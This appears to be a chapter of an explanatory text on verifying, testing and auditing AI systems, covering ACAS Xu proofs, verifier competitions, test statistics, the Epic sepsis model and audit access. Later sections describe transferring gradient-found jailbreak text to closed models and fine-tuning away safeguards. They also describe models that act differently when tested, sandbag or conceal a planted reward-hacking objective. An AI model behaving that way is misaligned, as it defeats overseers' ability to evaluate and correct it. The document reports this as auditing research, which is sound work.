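Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't prove that a network never gives bad advice between the cases they cover.

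The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. These are seven of them:

| Situation | What the network should do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Much the same | Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
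| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked |

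The check in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault also seen in simulations, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it.

The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they sometimes go on recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. People reviewed this behaviour and decided it was acceptable. Reluplex had correctly found that the networks broke the rule, but the rule didn't match what people wanted.

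Even the successful proofs cover only the model's advice. They do not show that two aircraft following it will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, settling 94% of the problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

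Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. In the original experiments, some of these problems took days and others never finished.

Much of the improvement comes from better bounds. The best tools bound each unit by a linear formula in the inputs instead of a fixed maximum. In the two-unit network, z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and in that range ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The other unit is likewise never more than (−z + 1)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels z and gives a bound of 1 without splitting into cases. The tools split cases only where these bounds are too loose, and they use graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

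The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers, though each had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than VGG16, and these are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This is doubtful, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and the transformer set left out problems with easy counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

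α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 problems about networks that researchers had trained to be robust. That figure is low partly because the set's creator chose many problems that the tool had previously settled only slowly or not at all.

Most of the image problems are about whether a small change to a particular picture can change the label the network gives it. One of the specially trained networks labels about 85% of small test photographs correctly. For about 60% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. A proof of stability alone would be weaker, because a network that gave every picture the same label would also be stable.

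Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The competition's organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding can also cause errors, because the theory usually assumes exact numbers but computers round. An input very close to the limit may therefore break a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another. Katz and colleagues proved that their method is sound with exact arithmetic, but they ran it with rounded numbers for speed and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

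Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as VGG16, and people ask much broader questions about a chatbot than whether one picture keeps its label.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think computability theory makes verifying AI impossible, and they often cite Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

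The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but a trained network of fixed size carries out a set number of operations and stops. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Trying them all would be certain to answer the question, but a computer that tried a billion billion inputs a second would need more than 10^22 years. The obstacle is computing time, which better methods can reduce, as they have for ACAS Xu.

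Even for programs in general, the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, discusses a similar confusion. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. Popular summaries presented this as showing that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. CSER points out that such a result would have huge implications for the well-established field of formal verification.

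Rice's theorem is more relevant to a deployed system in which a model writes and runs programs, because the system's behavior may then depend on almost any program. Developers can avoid part of the problem by stopping every program after a fixed time, or by allowing only kinds of programs they know how to check.

### Writing the specification

To verify a model, someone first has to write down exactly what it should do. This is fairly easy for image classifiers. "If no pixel of this photograph changes by more than 2 steps, the label stays the same" is a statement about numbers, and a verifier can use it directly.

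Nobody has yet turned "The chatbot gives honest advice" into a statement exact enough to prove. An exact version would have to specify which replies are honest in every possible conversation. That depends on what is true, what the information available to the model supports, and how the reader will understand the reply.

One set of competition problems, safeNLP, is an attempt to write specifications about language. Part of it concerns whether a chatbot admits to being a machine when asked. Its creators collected sentences that ask this, reworded them in various ways, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The specification requires a small network to recognise every point in the box as this kind of question. Other problems in the set do the same for medical queries. The best tools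 settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

A proof of this kind covers every point in the box, but a user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. A counterexample might be a point that no real sentence produces. The network only recognises the question, so the proof doesn't cover how the chatbot answers it.

Researchers can also use a second network to define the property they want to prove. In another set of problems, a network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance from the camera. There is no formula for how far away a vehicle in a picture looks, so the specification uses a second network's estimate. A proof then shows that this estimate matches the request. If the second network's estimates are inaccurate, the proof is still valid, but the picture may show the vehicle at the wrong distance. Researchers could train a network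 to detect honesty in the same way, but they would then need evidence that it does so accurately.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to cover what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they note that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argue that equally critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. They would make developers responsible for showing that a system is safe when its risk is above some level.

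Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move, so the proof could be about collisions instead of the system's advice.

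In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build world models good enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He writes that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading supporters of verification have mostly dismissed them.

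Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that one proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what all of human DNA does. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

Supporters of the proposal expect AI to make mathematical proofs far more practical, and the 2026 competition offers some evidence for this. Researchers created the runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But writing verifiers faster doesn't answer Dickson's objection, which is about the world model.

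His objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Engineers can describe the paths of two aircraft quite well with a few equations and leave a margin for error. A chatbot affects the world mainly through what people do after reading its answers, which nobody has equations for. For now, guarantees of this kind look realistic for narrow systems in settings that engineers know how to model.

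### Shorter proofs through understanding

People can use Reluplex and the competition tools without understanding how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, investigates whether understanding would help. They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and tried to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of lists right.

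The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four numbers in a list, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each further number in the list multiplies the total by 64. If someone works out that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most, they can instead compare the numbers two at a time to see how much more attention the larger one gets, then combine the results into a guarantee for whole lists. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs, so this part of the proof is far shorter.

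*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn an explanation of the network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. If the explanation is poor, the guarantee is still true, but it is weaker or takes longer to prove, so researchers can use the method to grade explanations, including ones that sound convincing. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that the strength of the guarantee indicates how faithful the explanation is.

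The main obstacle is small differences between the explanation and the real weights that follow no pattern, called structureless errors. Suppose there are 100 of these errors, and each moves a score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, they mostly cancel and shift the score by about 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all go the same way and shift it by 10. In a larger network, with many layers of such errors, the guarantee could become useless even if the explanation was nearly right.

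Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs. Their networks had a single layer and no ordinary neurons, so they were even simpler than the one that learned to add. The task also has an exact right answer, so the specification was easy to write.

### Proving which model ran

All these proofs require the weights. A customer of a closed language model doesn't have them, and usually can't tell whether the company ran the model it advertises or a cheaper one. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove, without revealing the weights, that it ran the advertised model.

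The company first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters that it calculates from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the company can't find a different set of weights that gives the same string. When a customer sends an input, the company returns the output with a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input.

To make the proof, the company writes the whole run of the model as a very long list of equations covering every addition and multiplication. The customer's software in effect checks random combinations of these equations rather than each one, chosen so that even one false equation would almost certainly make the check fail. The customer learns that the equations hold but nothing else about the weights. Checking the proof can be quick, but producing it takes far more computing than running the model, so the method requires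 a great deal of computing for large language models.

A chatbot also picks some of its words at random. The company would have to commit to the random numbers in advance, since otherwise it could run the model repeatedly and send only the answer it liked best.

The lender could use this method without revealing its weights. The Northtown branch would publish a commitment to (−1, 2, 0), mixed with a long random number so that nobody could find weights this simple by guessing. An applicant could then confirm that her score came from the same model as everyone else's. She still wouldn't know whether the model was accurate or fair, because the branch could produce an equally valid proof for a model that refuses everyone. If the website had swapped her two answers, the proof would be valid for the swapped ones. She could spot the mistake if the branch showed her the input it had used.

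## What testing can establish without understanding

A company can measure how well its model works without explanations or proofs by running it on examples whose right answers are known and counting the mistakes. This requires only black-box access, and it works the same way for a model with three weights or three trillion. Several philosophers and scientists argue that a good enough record makes it reasonable to rely on a model that nobody understands.

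### Reliability in place of transparency

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) calls his version of this view computational reliabilism. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight this way. For Durán, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs would be true most of the time across a suitable range of cases.

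Durán doesn't think a high test score is enough to show this. He also wants to know how well the builders used established scientific knowledge, and whether other researchers have replicated the results and found them consistent with what they already know.

Durán's example of a high score that means little is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no criminal convictions, and the rest were of people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network separated the two groups with a score of 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the original result was real. Durán replies that crime is a legal and social category, so nobody has grounds for believing that a face reveals it, however well the network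 sorts photographs. And if the two groups of photographs differed in some other way, such as how often people smiled, the network could use that difference to pass every test drawn from the same collection.

Durán's account handles this case well but is hard to apply to a closer one. He doesn't say how much each kind of evidence should count or what to do when they conflict. A hospital with a model that tests very well but has little science behind it would still have to decide for itself.

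### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models by comparing them to medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes his argument that doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and that results from rigorous testing are frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without knowing how it works. They have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, in the belief that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

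Critics answer that drug trials predict results at other hospitals better than tests of a model do. One model for detecting eye disease in diabetics did better than expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Critics also say that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what she based the decision on. If her patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials, she can decide against the drug.

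Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. They add that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation and still be wrong. Both points are fair, but the comparison only helps with differences that someone thinks to check. For example, comparing patients' ages would not have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand.

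The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than many models have met. A drug trial usually measures what happens to patients, while a typical test of a model measures whether its predictions were right. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who say that accurate predictions don't necessarily make patients healthier, partly because people respond differently to a machine's advice than to their own judgement. Someone who accepts London's argument should therefore want trials of models in use, with patients' health as the outcome. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found disagreement over whether explanations are necessary in medicine, with no trend over time toward either side.

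The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm gave a more practical defence of black boxes in the journal *Science* in 2019. She argued that they are worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results available, or when they suggest something for people to investigate. The network that helped mathematicians find a conjecture about knots is an example of the last case. Her first condition gives the least support to the uses people worry about most, such as medicine and criminal justice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

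### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. He defines trust as expecting the model to do a particular job to a particular standard. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually come to rely on the device.

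The lender's models show why interpretability isn't sufficient. Someone who reads the weights (−1, 2, 0) knows every decision the Northtown model can make, but she needs records of actual borrowers to know whether the people it approves will repay.

Shen's claim that running the model is sufficient needs more qualification than his paper's title suggests. He writes that a tester can measure performance directly if she has plenty of independent examples from the conditions where people will use the model and has defined exactly what counts as success. Otherwise she has to infer how the model will behave from other evidence. He also grants that interpretability can reduce the data she needs and help when people haven't fully worked out what they want from a model.

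Suppose the lender adds a comments box to its form, and a dishonest programmer writes a rule that approves anyone who types a certain string of ten letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so a tester with unlimited access to the form would almost certainly never find it. A reviewer who read the code would see the rule at once. If the programmer had instead trained a large neural network to respond to the string, reading the weights might not reveal this either.

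### Errors that tests can miss

Creel distinguishes transparency about an algorithm, its code and a particular run. She argues that scientists shouldn't rely on a good track record alone, partly because transparency makes artefacts easier to detect. An artefact is a result that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted, such as a pattern that comes from the software rather than the thing under study. Often the only way to check a computed result is with another computation, so the scientist has to look at how the program produced it.

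Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. Physicists have considered giving this job to neural networks, which are faster but produce no explanation of why they keep one collision and discard another. If a network systematically discarded the traces of an unknown particle, the evidence would be gone.

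A reliabilist could suggest testing the network on simulated collisions or keeping a small random sample of what it discards. Both would catch some errors, but a simulation includes only the kinds of particle that someone thought to simulate, and a random sample is unlikely to contain an event that occurs once in a trillion collisions. So Creel is right that some errors will escape testing. Her remedy is also limited, because nobody can yet make a large network transparent enough to rule out such errors. For now, physicists must either use a large network with tests they know to be incomplete or choose a simpler method.

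### Three thousand clean tests

Even where testers can recognise every error, they may not run enough tests to see a rare one. A system that is right "most of the time" could still occasionally make a disastrous mistake. Durán notes that the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors. Tests can put an upper limit on how common these errors are.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

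(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day, that could still mean as many as 10,000 daily failures.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day this allows in ten million uses |
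|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column gives the number of failures that the tests can't rule out, not a forecast. The model may never fail. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A result with 95% confidence can still be wrong by chance. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about one in twenty batches of 3,000 tests will show no failures. A developer who ran twenty batches on such a model would have a 64% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and could mislead others by reporting only that one.

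### What the calculation assumes

The tests have to be independent for this limit to hold. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each in 30 different wordings, and the model always handles every wording of a question the same way. The tester then has the equivalent of 100 tests, and the limit is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The test cases also have to come from the conditions in which the model will be used. The Northtown model's results on Northtown borrowers are little evidence of how it would do in Southtown, and adding more Northtown records would not change that. Some chatbot users deliberately look for questions that make the model fail, so failures may be much more common among their questions than in a sample of ordinary ones. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is a growing concern among the evaluators interviewed for NPR's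 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. One of them, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

The model also has to stay the same. After an update, the tester has to start again unless there is reason to think the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. Changes to the surrounding software can also make retesting necessary, as when the lender's website swapped two answers.

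Finally, the tester has to be able to recognize a failure. If the people grading a chatbot's medical advice notice only half of its dangerous answers, finding none in 3,000 supports an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of dangerous answers, instead of 0.1%. The graders are unlikely to know what share they miss.

A proof would avoid the sampling problem, but nobody can yet state most requirements for a chatbot precisely enough to prove that it meets them.

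### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n rule uses only whether the model passed each test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on another. The model may have passed on two questions even though its chance of giving a dangerous answer was one in 10,000 for the first and one in a billion for the second.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of questions to forecast what will happen with many more. Each question has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour being studied, and they base the forecast on the highest of these probabilities in the sample.

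Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. A developer who asked each of the 10,000 questions once would very probably see no dangerous answers. But the riskiest question's chance grew tenfold each time the number of questions did. If this continues, the riskiest of a million questions will produce a dangerous answer about once in every hundred tries.

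This gets more information from a small sample than counting failures does, but the forecast depends on the pattern continuing beyond the questions tested. The sample still has to resemble what users will ask. If a dangerous answer depends on something like the lender's ten-letter string, which has no effect until someone types it exactly, the sampled questions will give no sign of it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

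Hundreds of US hospitals have adopted a model for predicting sepsis whose performance was poorly understood, even though its mathematics was well understood. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment helps, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. The model, sold by Epic Systems, calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software.

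The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the lender's but with more inputs and an extra term in the loss that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

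*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the model's training data. The study compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63.

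The hospital's threshold for an alert was a score of 6 out of 100. At that setting, the results of Wong and colleagues work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given many of those patients timely antibiotics. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, who had not received them.

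Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, Healthcare IT News reported. But a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts and missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

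The gap between the two sets of results came largely from different definitions. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and wasn't the one that matters to patients.

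Kamran and colleagues then showed how much the result depends on which of the model's scores a tester counts. They took the highest score up to a chosen moment from each of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
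| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The weights and the patients are the same in every row. But the model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A test that includes those later scores credits the model with what the doctor already knew. The model did slightly worse than a coin toss before any sign of treatment, when a warning would have been most useful.

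The case gives some support to both sides of the debate about transparency. The researchers in Michigan measured the model's failure without needing its weights, as Shen would expect. Creel could answer that anyone who saw antibiotics among the inputs had reason to distrust a good test result. But no one could have worked out the figure of 0.47 from the inputs alone, because it depended on when doctors in Michigan ordered treatment.

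For the same reason, nobody could tell how well the model worked just by understanding logistic regression. A statistician with all the weights could have calculated any patient's score. But to know how many cases the model would catch, she would also have needed to know which patients a hospital treats and what its doctors do before the score rises, and both vary from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

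Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Although it is harder to read, it performed better than the first version at the same places, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. This time the results were close to what Epic had reported.

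Its performance still varied widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at the four health systems did not have sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't give them a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

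The new model was already in use during the study, so it could have influenced the outcome it was meant to predict. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

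They recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

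## What an audit can establish, and with what access

Wong and colleagues could check Epic's first sepsis model without its weights because the hospital in Michigan had kept records of the model's scores and each patient's outcome. Auditors work similarly, comparing a system with stated criteria and reporting to someone outside the team that built it. Whether they can do this depends heavily on what records the system's owner has kept.

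A system is auditable if someone has stated the criteria clearly enough that the system could fail them, there is evidence relevant to those criteria (such as logs of inputs, outputs and outcomes), and the auditor can confirm that the version she reviews is the version in use. Auditability is different from interpretability, which is whether people can follow how the model gets from an input to an output.

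Suppose the lender replaces its three weights with a large neural network that nobody can explain. It adopts the rule that changing an applicant's sex on the form must never change the decision, and it stores every application and decision along with a copy of the network. An auditor can take last year's 10,000 applications, change the answer about sex on each one, run the network again and count how many decisions change. If 40 do, the lender has broken its rule, and she doesn't need to know why. (She would need a different test to catch a network that guesses an applicant's sex from the other answers.)

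Suppose the Northtown branch keeps its old model and prints the weights on the office wall, but saves no applications and no record of changes to its website. Anyone can understand the model, but if a customer says the website swapped her two answers last March, no auditor can find out whether it did.

An auditor can easily confirm which version a lender is running when the whole model is one file. She calculates a short string, called a hash, from the weights she reviewed and checks that the file on the lender's server gives the same string. This isn't enough for a chatbot, because the system around the weights can change while the weights stay the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A company might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model, and any of these changes can make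 an audit out of date. A company also tends to run many models and versions at once, so auditors can be right about its best-known product and miss a riskier one that only its staff use.

Someone who can't see the weights could ask for a cryptographic proof of which model ran, but producing one for a large model still takes a great deal of computation, and the proof doesn't cover the filters. Brundage and colleagues mention a rougher check, in which auditors record a statistical signature of the model they reviewed and look for it in the deployed one. This could reveal that a company had substituted a cheaper model, but it could easily miss a small change that affects one answer in a million.

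### What each kind of access allows

An auditor who can only send queries can run test sets and try to provoke failures by hand. If she gets a dangerous answer, she has proved that the system can give one. If she gets none, she can estimate an upper limit on how common such answers are among questions like hers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under review. Documents can't replace this access, since they may describe the system that the company meant to build.

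*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains how even a little extra information can help auditors. For example, some companies reveal the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, which the paper classes as a form of grey-box access. Suppose the model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a question with a particular dangerous sentence. An auditor who sees only the model's replies would have to ask about 10,000 times to expect to see that sentence once. With the probabilities, she can calculate the chance directly by multiplying together the probabilities of each successive word in the sentence.

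With the parameters, the auditor can also use calculus to search for failures. During training, gradient descent keeps the examples fixed and changes the parameters. She can instead keep the parameters fixed and change the input in whatever direction makes a failure more likely. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and backpropagation gives her the slope for each in a single pass. With only queries, she would have to change each number slightly and rerun the model, which takes about 150,000 runs for one step of the search. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones for this reason.

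Text is harder to search this way because a word can't change by a small amount, but researchers have found methods that work. They produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models, by using the gradients of an open model to find text that made the open model misbehave, then trying the same text on the closed ones. These texts often look like gibberish, so someone typing questions by hand would be very unlikely to think of them.

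White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but the model may still contain the information needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. Trying this shows an auditor what a criminal could do with the model if its weights leaked. Anyone with suitable hardware can already fine-tune an open-weight model in this way.

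Finally, she can look at the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries alone, she can only compare conversations and look for signs of this. With the activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the activations probably don't contain this information, so the chatbot can't be using it to adjust its answers. That is stronger evidence than a few hundred conversations with no sign of adjustment, although a better classifier might still succeed. If the classifier succeeds, she knows only that the information is there, and still has to test whether the chatbot uses it.

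To learn why a developer built a model as it did, auditors need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. Auditors of widely used datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that the datasets' creators had overlooked. Knowing what a company has already tested also helps auditors choose different tests.

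| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | What does the system do with these inputs? How often does it fail on a sample? | Does it fail on inputs that nobody would think to try? |
| Parameters and activations | Can a search with gradients find a failure? Can further training bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? | What was in the training data? Did the developer choose the right target? |
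| Training data, code, documents and staff | What did the developer train the model to predict, and from whose data? Which problems did the company already know about? | What has the model learned, and how does it behave? |

Companies have resisted giving auditors this much access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable if "performance" means accuracy on ordinary cases, but much less convincing for rare failures or hidden abilities.

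Companies also fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own programs on the company's computers without being able to copy the weights, or having auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors already do.

Because audits differ widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each one with one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, mostly querying different versions of it. They may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a company that is deceiving them. At the next level, they see some of the model's internals and interview staff in several departments. At the highest level, they would verify everything continuously and could rule out any serious deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues did not think either of the top two levels was feasible yet.

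### Looking for a planted secret

It is hard to judge an audit when nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers can address this by giving a model a secret flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting faults in the scoring, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. In another 2025 exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

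People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, and one model isn't enough to compare methods. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models and used an AI agent as the auditor. They made copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden habits. One habit is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

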